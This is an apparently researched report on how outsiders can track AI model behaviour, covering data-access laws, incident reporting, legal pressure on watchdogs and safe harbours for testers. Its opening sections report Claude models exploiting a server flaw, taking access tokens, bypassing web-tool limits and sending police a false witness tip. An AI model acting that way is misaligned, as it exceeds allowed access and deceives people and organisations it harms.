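Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. One of the models in Anthropic's July report, an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into other organisations' systems. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The framework would give the US government a closer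 look at that work but would not let trackers test the models.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic described several more actions, in four categories, that it had found only through its own logs (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool.

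In the first category, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and found a flaw in that code that let the model run commands. In another case, Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map.

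Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-documented case, in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote to the police that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the killer.

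Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later. It told the police on October 7 according to news reports, or October 8 by its own account. That was 81 or 82 days after the submission was made, and 9 or 10 days after Anthropic found it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it, marked as spam and never forwarded. The model had written it as though it were a witness and left the name and contact fields empty, so even someone who read the tip would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model wrote it.

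An outside tracker had no way to find the tip either. Haiku 4.5 sent it during an automated internal test, so there was no user to post a screenshot, and testing the public API would not have shown what the model was doing elsewhere. Journalists had nothing to report until Anthropic disclosed it. Website operators sometimes notice odd traffic, and the operator of one link-shortening service did contact Anthropic, but each operator has records of only one site.

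Outsiders still cannot check Anthropic's incident count, because Anthropic has not published one. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, the share of runs affected and the names of the organisations. One of the few figures came from a US State Department official, who told Axios that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May, none of which the department processed (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

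### How much the logs can establish

A developer's count can be incomplete too. For its July report, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. Staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

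The four incidents occurred in seven test runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wide search. The first three occurred in six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the July search. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave it no opportunity to do so, and both searches may have missed cases.

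A tester who controls the experiment can give a clearer rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 on a security exercise 43 times with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of those runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This rate applies to that exercise, with the usual cyber safeguards off, and is weak evidence of how Claude behaves when a customer asks it to book a hotel.

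A developer can also search its logs for a problem and report that it found none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for cases in which a model broke out of the company's sandbox, the software meant to isolate it during tests. Anthropic found no such cases, although models had made use of various configuration mistakes. Outsiders have to take such a finding on trust unless someone independent can repeat the search.

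### Company programmes for researchers

AI companies run programmes for outside researchers, but these mostly make existing access cheaper. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, for example, has offered up to $1,000 of API credits, enough for roughly five or six rounds of AI Watchman's questions to GPT-5. The credits would not give researchers access to real users' conversations or the dates of system prompt changes, and the contract terms that restrict some kinds of testing may still apply.

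Anthropic's agreement with METR goes much further. METR's investigators can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, whom Anthropic has permitted to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. METR should be able to say whether Anthropic's account of the four incidents is sound. A tracker would need this kind of access every month, and from more than one company.

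Metaxa and Engler doubt that voluntary access will last, because of what happened with social media. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, in 2024. AI companies have a similar reason to restrict access, since the data they share can end up in a critical study. Metaxa and Engler also argue that cooperating improves companies' products and reputations. This may be true in the long run, but a company can withdraw access as soon as the results become embarrassing.

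### Conversations donated by users

Users can bypass the company by giving researchers their own conversations. ChatGPT lets people download their history, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Donated histories have an advantage over test accounts because they include the effects of memory and personal settings on actual users.

Another approach is to offer a free chatbot to people who let researchers collect their conversations. WildChat, a dataset released in 2024, contains a million conversations with OpenAI's models gathered this way. But people were using the researchers' website, so the replies came without ChatGPT's system prompt and memory. Metaxa and Engler say that efforts to save conversations are isolated and limited in time, which makes them a poor basis for tracking change.

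Suppose 1,000 people each donate 100 conversations, and a certain behaviour appears in none of them. If the conversations were independent and typical of all use, a tracker could say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. In practice they would be neither independent nor typical. People who volunteer differ from those who don't, and many will delete conversations about their health or their employer before donating. Donations are therefore better for finding out what personalised answers look like than for estimating how common a behaviour is.

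### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The strongest legal right to data is in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines. Article 40 applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A request for data that is not public goes through these steps:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. For ChatGPT, the regulator that decides is Ireland's, because OpenAI has its EU base there.
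2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. The project also has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections or fundamental rights, or how the company reduces them.
3. The regulator sends the company a request. The company has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it has to propose an alternative.
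4. The researcher receives the data or works on it in a secure environment.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first such decision about an AI chatbot. It had been unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that it does because the law should look at what a service does for its users.

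Researchers cannot yet use the designation to obtain ChatGPT's data. The law firm Slaughter and May puts OpenAI's compliance deadline at January 2027. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini app have no designation of their own. However, a researcher could argue that Article 40 already covers AI inside services that the Commission designated in 2023, such as Grok's replies on X or the AI-generated answers in Google Search.

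It is also uncertain how much ChatGPT data researchers will get. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service. An important one for trackers is whether Article 40 covers private conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. Article 40 also has an easier route for public data, which is useful on X but would yield very little from a chatbot whose conversations are mostly private.

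If the Irish regulator interprets the law broadly, researchers could measure how often ChatGPT misinforms European voters. Someone studying whether a coding agent had become careless would probably not qualify, because that is hard to present as a systemic risk to the EU.

### Mandatory incident reports

Three laws require developers to report serious incidents, and in each case the report goes to an authority first.

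| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An annual report from the office |
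| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | Usually 15 days | No duty to publish the reports |

SB 53 exempts the individual reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. The annual totals will help a little. If California counted 12 incidents in a year and trackers had found only three, the trackers would know they had missed most of the incidents, but not which models were involved or how heavily people had used those models.

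The laws also cover only grave events. SB 53 requires a report when a catastrophic risk causes harm, when a theft of model weights or a loss of control leads to death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A false tip in a spam folder meets none of these tests. It would probably not count under the AI Act either, which covers harms such as deaths, serious property damage and breaches of fundamental rights.

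SB 53 does cover models that companies use only internally. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from that use. These summaries are confidential too.

After Anthropic's disclosure in October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". It told Anthropic that it expected full transparency with the public as well as the affected organisations. If companies complied, trackers would learn about many more cases like the one in Philadelphia. But Curi and colleagues note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the rule or what the penalties would be.

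### Why companies keep data back

Privacy is the best reason for withholding conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and removing their names often leaves enough detail to identify them. But researchers can learn a lot without taking copies of the conversations. When Aaron Chatterji and colleagues studied how people use ChatGPT in 2025, software classified the messages so that no person had to read them. To compare usage with people's occupations, they worked in a secure data room that released results only for groups of at least 100 users. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, but outsiders could follow the same rules.

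Companies also cite security. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a good reason to withhold names until the organisations have fixed the flaws, but it does not explain why the report omits the number of incidents, which would not help an attacker break into a university server. People could also study system prompts to get round a safeguard, but Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps.

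Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding usage figures than for withholding training methods. Competitors could learn something from a precise monthly count of agent sessions, but they could learn much less from a count that was six months old or rounded to the nearest ten million, and trackers could still use it.

The concern about copying mainly applies to hidden reasoning, because detailed reasoning is especially useful for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Audits pose less of this risk because many need only a few thousand examples, and a researcher who reads them on the company's computers cannot copy millions.

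Access through a secure setting therefore answers most of these objections, but readers then have to trust the people who were let in, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. Anthropic chose METR and can decline to extend the agreement, whereas under Article 40 a regulator approves the researchers. A company could also offer an unrepresentative set of logs, which researchers could guard against by drawing their own random sample from a complete index of sessions.

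## Lawsuits, subpoenas, insurance and funding

Researchers who test a model without asking the company can choose their own questions and publish what they like. But a company that dislikes the results can close the researchers' accounts, sue them or demand their documents. Most of the relevant court cases involve social media or news ratings, so they are better evidence of how the law works than of how often AI companies will use it.

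Trackers face four main legal risks, which work roughly as follows in the United States.

| Legal risk | What the claimant must show | What protects a tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms of service | The tracker accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Terms that allow the testing, the lack of a provable loss, and laws against suits meant to silence speech |
| Computer misuse | The tracker entered a computer, or a closed part of one, without authorisation and (in a civil suit) usually caused at least $5,000 in losses | An account that the company itself granted |
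| Defamation | The tracker published a false statement of fact that harmed the company's reputation, and was at fault in doing so | Truth, opinion based on disclosed facts, and laws against suits meant to silence speech |
| Demands for documents in other people's lawsuits | The documents are relevant to the case, and producing them is not an undue burden | The right to object, and some protection for confidential sources and supporters |

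### Terms of service

Developers' terms restrict automated testing of chatbots more than testing of APIs. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users forbade them to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's consumer terms barred access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user had an API key or explicit permission.

Under the terms of service, a tracker can run thousands of questions through an API, but needs permission to do the same in the app that most people use. Researchers can type questions into the app by hand, but this is slow and limits how often they can repeat each one. The terms therefore push trackers towards the API, which reveals less than the app about system prompts, memory and other software around the model.

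OpenAI's terms also forbade users to bypass its "safety mitigations". A tracker that asks ordinary questions about voting is unlikely to break that rule, but testing whether a disguised request can get past a model's safeguards does break it, even if the purpose is to report the weakness.

A company can usually enforce such terms without going to court, by suspending the account. A suspension leaves a permanent gap in the tracker's series. Researchers who open a new account to get around a ban weaken their legal position.

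To win damages, the company would have to show that the breach itself caused a loss. In July 2023, X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued for such damages against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised the network for leaving hateful posts and disinformation online. X Corp. claimed that the Center had broken the network's terms by scraping (collecting posts with software) and that the resulting reports had driven away advertisers.

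The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and three other groups filed a brief supporting the Center. They argued that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to collect damages for harm to its reputation. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, finding that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X appealed, so the ruling may not be final.

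The case was about social media posts, but its reasoning applies quite directly to AI. If a tracker broke a ban on automated queries and then published an embarrassing refusal rate, the developer's largest loss would probably come from the publication. The developer could more easily claim the cost of the queries than that loss, but a tracker with a paid account would already have covered that cost.

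### Laws against suits meant to silence speech

The judge relied partly on California's law against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. In a SLAPP, the claimant uses the cost of the legal process to punish or silence a critic, and may not need to win. Most US states have laws against them. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then show a reasonable chance of winning. Otherwise, the court dismisses the claim and the claimant normally pays the defendant's legal fees.

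There is no federal anti-SLAPP law, and state anti-SLAPP laws do not apply to claims under federal statutes. Federal courts also disagree about whether to apply the state laws to other claims. Those in California apply most of that state's law, but the federal appeals court that covers Texas held in 2019 that Texas's law does not apply in federal court. A company that can choose where to sue can therefore partly control how well its critic is protected.

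### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them. Someone who is entitled to see information does not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

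Under that reading, a researcher who sends questions through a paid account is unlikely to be hacking, even if the company's terms forbid those questions. Borrowing someone else's login is much riskier, and so is continuing after the company has revoked access. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a firm had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

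X also brought a hacking claim against the Center, alleging that it had used another organisation's login to reach a commercial database of posts. The claim failed because X's losses did not come from technological harm such as damaged data. An AI company would face the same problem if it sued a tracker that had only asked its model a few thousand questions.

Criminal prosecution is a separate risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy covers researchers looking for flaws that would let someone steal users' data, but it less clearly covers tests for political bias or false medical advice.

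### Defamation and X's suit against Media Matters

In a defamation case, a tracker's defense depends partly on whether its evidence supports what it published. "GPT-4.1 refused to repeat three of these ten pages" is a statement of fact that saved replies can prove. "That is too many refusals" is an opinion, which US law generally protects if readers can see the facts behind it. "OpenAI ordered the refusals to please a politician" is an allegation of fact, and adding "in our opinion" would not give it the protection that opinions get.

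A large AI developer suing for defamation would probably count as a public figure, so it would have to prove that the tracker's publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. An honest mistake in a grading program would not meet that standard, although refusing to look at evidence of the mistake before publishing might help the developer's case.

A lawsuit over a published report can last a long time even when the report's basic facts are right. In November 2023 Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that advertisements from large companies had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Within days, X sued in a federal court in Texas for business disparagement, a claim similar to defamation that concerns false statements about a company's products or services.

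X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared there. It said that Media Matters had followed selected extremist accounts and major advertisers and refreshed the page until their posts and ads appeared together, and that almost no ordinary user would have seen these pairings. *X Corp's lawsuit and Texas's investigation into Media Matters for America*, a statement by the American free-speech group FIRE, called the suit a classic SLAPP and argued that X was complaining about the impression the report gave, and that the law protects critical opinion.

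Judge Reed O'Connor nevertheless refused to dismiss the case in August 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock*). In October 2024, an appeals court paused an order to hand over information about donors. In April 2026, O'Connor ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

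X has also sued in Ireland and Singapore, where American free-speech defences do not automatically apply. A US court blocked those suits, but an appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object. Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on its defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025).

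The dispute concerns advertising on a social network, but AI trackers use a similar method. Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot the same question 1,000 times and publishes the one reply that praises a dictator. The reply is genuine, but the developer could say the report gave a false impression of how the chatbot behaves. Publishing the prompt and the number of tries would answer most of that complaint, but the developer could still sue. Media Matters was still producing documents 29 months after X filed its case.

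### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can impose some of the same costs without suing the tracker. In a US federal lawsuit, each side's lawyers can subpoena people outside the case, formally demanding documents or testimony, without first getting a judge's approval. A recipient can object in writing, and the company then has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

OpenAI used subpoenas in this way in 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns its competitor xAI, had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Several nonprofits opposed the same plan. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an investigation for The Verge, lists seven that had revealed they received subpoenas:

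- the Midas Project, which compares AI companies' conduct with their promises
- Encode, which campaigned for California's SB 53
- the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index
- the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that gives grants in the Bay Area
- Ekō, a campaign group
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute publish trackers, but they seem to have received the subpoenas because they criticised OpenAI's structure. The Midas Project had helped to publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page account of how the company had changed. It had also organised an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, asking OpenAI to be more transparent about its plans.

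On August 19, 2025, a man came to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, to deliver two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. Johnston was away and later received them by email. The requests covered any links to Musk, but also the name of every funder, the date and amount of each contribution, and all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure.

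Johnston said that in practice that meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about the restructuring. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have revealed to OpenAI which of them had spoken to a critic. For a tracker that relies on such sources, losing their trust could do more lasting damage than legal fees.

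Other recipients got similar demands. OpenAI sent Encode nine requests, including one for all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the full list, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post highly critical of the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to search for documents about two other California bills.

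### OpenAI's explanation and the court's response

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding or coordinating its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and, in Kwon's view, had not fully disclosed its funding. The other groups had run campaigns that backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Kwon called subpoenas routine in litigation and said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those funders owned stakes in competitors.

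OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, since it had filed its own claims accusing him of harassment. One subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, also had a real connection with him, having received $10 million from him in 2015. But neither fact justifies asking the Midas Project for every funder and every document about OpenAI's structure. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year and, unlike Encode, had filed nothing in the case.

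Michael Page, a litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later joined the campaign against its restructuring, made the same distinction. He accepted that OpenAI could ask outsiders for evidence of harassment by Musk, but only through narrow and well-founded requests. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told The Verge that it was hard to see how the nonprofits' funding was relevant to the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also critical, posting that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

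A magistrate judge had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, but said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain on that basis. On August 29 the judge blocked further discovery about the offer and any role Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The order did not decide whether the nonprofits' subpoenas were valid.

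Encode objected to the requests for private communications, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, says OpenAI never replied. Kwon later said that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to produce everything requested. Objecting therefore worked reasonably well for people who had lawyers. Encode's lawyers did not charge, which Calvin said saved the group thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $30,000 legal bill would have equaled at least 40% of the Midas Project's annual income.

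In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The reason for the dismissal was unrelated to the nonprofits.

These subpoenas are the closest example of an AI developer putting legal pressure on AI trackers. Any group that publishes criticism of a company could receive one when that company is in court with someone else. Anti-SLAPP laws offer little help because they are designed to get claims dismissed, and a subpoena is not a claim against its recipient.

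### The refused insurance

After the subpoenas arrived, Johnston tried to buy insurance against legal costs. Every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. "It kind of made us uninsurable", he told The Verge, and he described this as another way of constraining speech.

The founder's explanation is plausible, because insurers price policies by the chance of a claim, and a recent subpoena from a large company suggests more legal trouble ahead, whether or not the group did anything wrong. But this is one person's account, and the other insurers may have had different reasons. A one-person watchdog that accuses rich companies of misconduct would be a poor risk even without a subpoena.

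Insurance matters because each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. An uninsured tracker could be right about every fact and still run out of money before a judge decides the case. Universities can often cover their staff, so the problem mainly affects small nonprofits and hobbyists. The Midas Project still spoke out after being refused insurance, accusing OpenAI of violating SB 53 about six months after the subpoenas.

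### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Governments can demand documents as well. NewsGuard, which runs the false-claims test for chatbots, earns much of its income by rating the reliability of news sites. Advertisers use the ratings to decide where to advertise. Before he became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, Andrew Ferguson accused the company of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. NewsGuard says it applies the same apolitical criteria to every site.

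On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but does not require a lawsuit. It was one of 17 sent to various organisations, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. The FTC said it was investigating whether the online advertising industry had conspired to deprive "disfavored" media of revenue. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the demand covered the company's rating methods, journalistic materials and communications, and the names of its employees since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and held at least ten working sessions with the agency, which kept asking for more.

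The FTC also pressured NewsGuard's customers. It approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard, represented by FIRE, sued in February 2026. It argued that the FTC was retaliating against it for its perceived views, that the investigation was unjustified and too burdensome, and that the merger condition punished protected speech.

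The FTC withdrew its demand on April 16, 2026, saying that a settlement with three more advertising companies had removed the need for the records. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse because it restricted those companies from using NewsGuard's ratings too. Judge Dabney Friedrich then declined to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling did not decide whether the FTC had broken the law.

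NewsGuard appealed. In June it told the appeals court that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges later questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered. The appeal is the latest known stage of the case.

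Media Matters did better against a similar demand. In August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC from enforcing it, according to Chen and Moore's case summary, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The judge found that Media Matters could probably show that the FTC would not have sent the demand without a wish to retaliate. In October the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend that ruling while the FTC appealed. One difference between the cases is that the FTC had dropped its demand to NewsGuard by the time Friedrich ruled, while its demand to Media Matters was still in force.

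Both disputes concern news and advertising, and the FTC's demand to NewsGuard was not about its chatbot tests. But an agency with the same powers could ask an AI tracker for its prompts, grading notes and correspondence. A tracker that scores political answers is particularly exposed, since officials may see its choice of questions as biased. The merger condition, a more unusual threat, shows that a government can reduce a tracker's income without ordering it to change its ratings.

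### Safe harbours for research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow the companies' rules for reporting problems. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue the researchers, and the second is a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing.

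The second promise is harder to keep, because an automated filter cannot easily tell a researcher who asks how to make a weapon from a criminal who asks the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers before they start, or that companies could suspend accounts first but offer a fair appeal. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting their proposal.

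The legal promise would give little protection to malicious users who claim to be researchers, because it depends on how a person behaved. It would not cover someone who sold a weakness to criminals or published other people's private data. The technical promise carries more risk if a company grants it to anyone who asks, which is the best argument for independent approval. Companies would still lose some control over who tests their models, which is largely the purpose of the proposal.

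In 2025 Longpre, Klyman and colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, borrowing from how software companies handle security flaws. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with details such as the system affected, how to reproduce the problem and who might be harmed. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports and would legally protect the people who sent them. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer that might have the same flaw, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

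Such a centre would help trackers because its standard reports would preserve the prompt, version and date needed to check a claim. If the reports eventually became public, they would also form an incident record with much more technical detail than news stories. The proposal would do less for trackers of gradual change, since a rise in refusals from 10% to 15% is hard to describe as a reproducible flaw.

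Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic has paid outsiders since 2024 to find general methods of defeating its safeguards, though participants have to follow the programme's rules about what to test. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published standard safe-harbour wording that its customers can adopt for good-faith AI research.

The broadest commitment is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, through the courts or by technical means, against independent evaluators who test their most advanced models and publish the findings. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The commitment applies to evaluators a company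 has given access, so a hobbyist with an ordinary account may not be protected.

American lawmakers have done less. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers at their own company, but not outside testers. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main obstacles were terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption from copyright law would not remove.

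Even a universal safe harbour would leave much of the risk. It would not have prevented OpenAI's subpoenas, which concerned campaigning and funding rather than model testing, or the FTC's demands, which came from a government agency. A tracker that only reads company documents does not need permission to test models, but it still needs protection from the legal costs of defending what it publishes.

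### Who pays for trackers

Trackers have to pay for servers, staff and model queries. The AI Incident Database began looking for corporate sponsors in January 2026, after heavy traffic exceeded its free server capacity. In November 2025, users and possibly AI agents transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times, according to *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026).

McGregor does not think charitable grants are well suited to maintaining a project, and hopes to get long-term support from firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services, which help other companies follow rules and avoid accidents. The nonprofit behind the database offered a limited number of these firms a one-year trial partnership, led by Trustible. Sponsors would get direct input into the database's development, early and guaranteed access to its data, and the chance to advertise the connection.

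Compliance firms are a safer source of money than AI developers, whose products appear in the database. But they still have an interest in its results, because companies worried about AI incidents are more likely to buy their services. A compliance firm that sponsors the database would benefit from a broad definition of harm or a rising incident count, and might also want incidents sorted into categories that match what it sells.

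Early access gives sponsors an advantage but does not change the records. Sponsors' direct input into development is the greater concern, because it could affect what the database collects and how it labels those records. The database's published editorial guide offers some protection, because outsiders can check whether a new record meets the rules. The database would be better protected if it also published sponsors' requests and kept sponsors out of decisions about individual incidents.

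Other trackers have conflicts of interest that readers can find if they look. AI Stupid Level sells a service that is more useful if models change often. NewsGuard sells AI companies data intended to keep false claims out of their chatbots' answers, so a chatbot's poor result in its tests can help it find customers. The Future of Life Institute, which received a donation from Musk years ago, grades both OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Its July 2026 AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI well above xAI, which does not suggest favouritism towards Musk, but readers should still know about the donation.

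Disclosing such a conflict shows readers which results to check most carefully, though the conflict remains. For example, readers who know that a co-founder of Together AI worked on Gao and colleagues' test can cheaply rerun it on that company's endpoints.

The timing of a disclosure matters too. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing models, in November 2024. In December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier and admitted that it should have negotiated for more openness. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for them.

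## How trackers word what they find

A tracker that cannot afford a lawsuit or has no inside access to the company it describes has to choose its words carefully. In every record, editors at the AI Incident Database summarise events they did not witness, and the titles often name a company or a person.

Atherton and McGregor set out the wording rules in the database's editorial guide, whose second version appeared on October 1, 2026. The guide's governing principle is that the database records public allegations of harm and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". An incident title therefore summarizes what the sources support. It does not mean that anyone broke the law or that a product had a technical fault.

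### Matching words to evidence

The guide links the wording of a title to the kind of evidence behind it. The examples below use an imaginary lender to show how the rules work.

| Evidence | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An allegation or pending lawsuit | Use "allegedly", "reportedly", "purportedly" or "was alleged to have" | Lender's AI tool allegedly rejected applicants because of their age |
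| The company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | State the admitted event directly and hedge the rest | Lender's AI tool wrongly rejected 400 applicants, allegedly because of their age |
| A court or regulator formally finds a violation | State the finding directly and name the body if useful | Regulator found that lender's AI tool discriminated by age |
| A settlement without an admission | Keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged | Lender's AI tool allegedly rejected applicants because of their age |
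| A dispute over whether material is genuine or AI-generated | Attribute the judgement | Video of lender's chief executive reportedly identified as AI-generated |

Editors do not change the wording after a settlement, because companies often pay to end a case without conceding anything. They are similarly cautious about an apology, since it may not cover every allegation.

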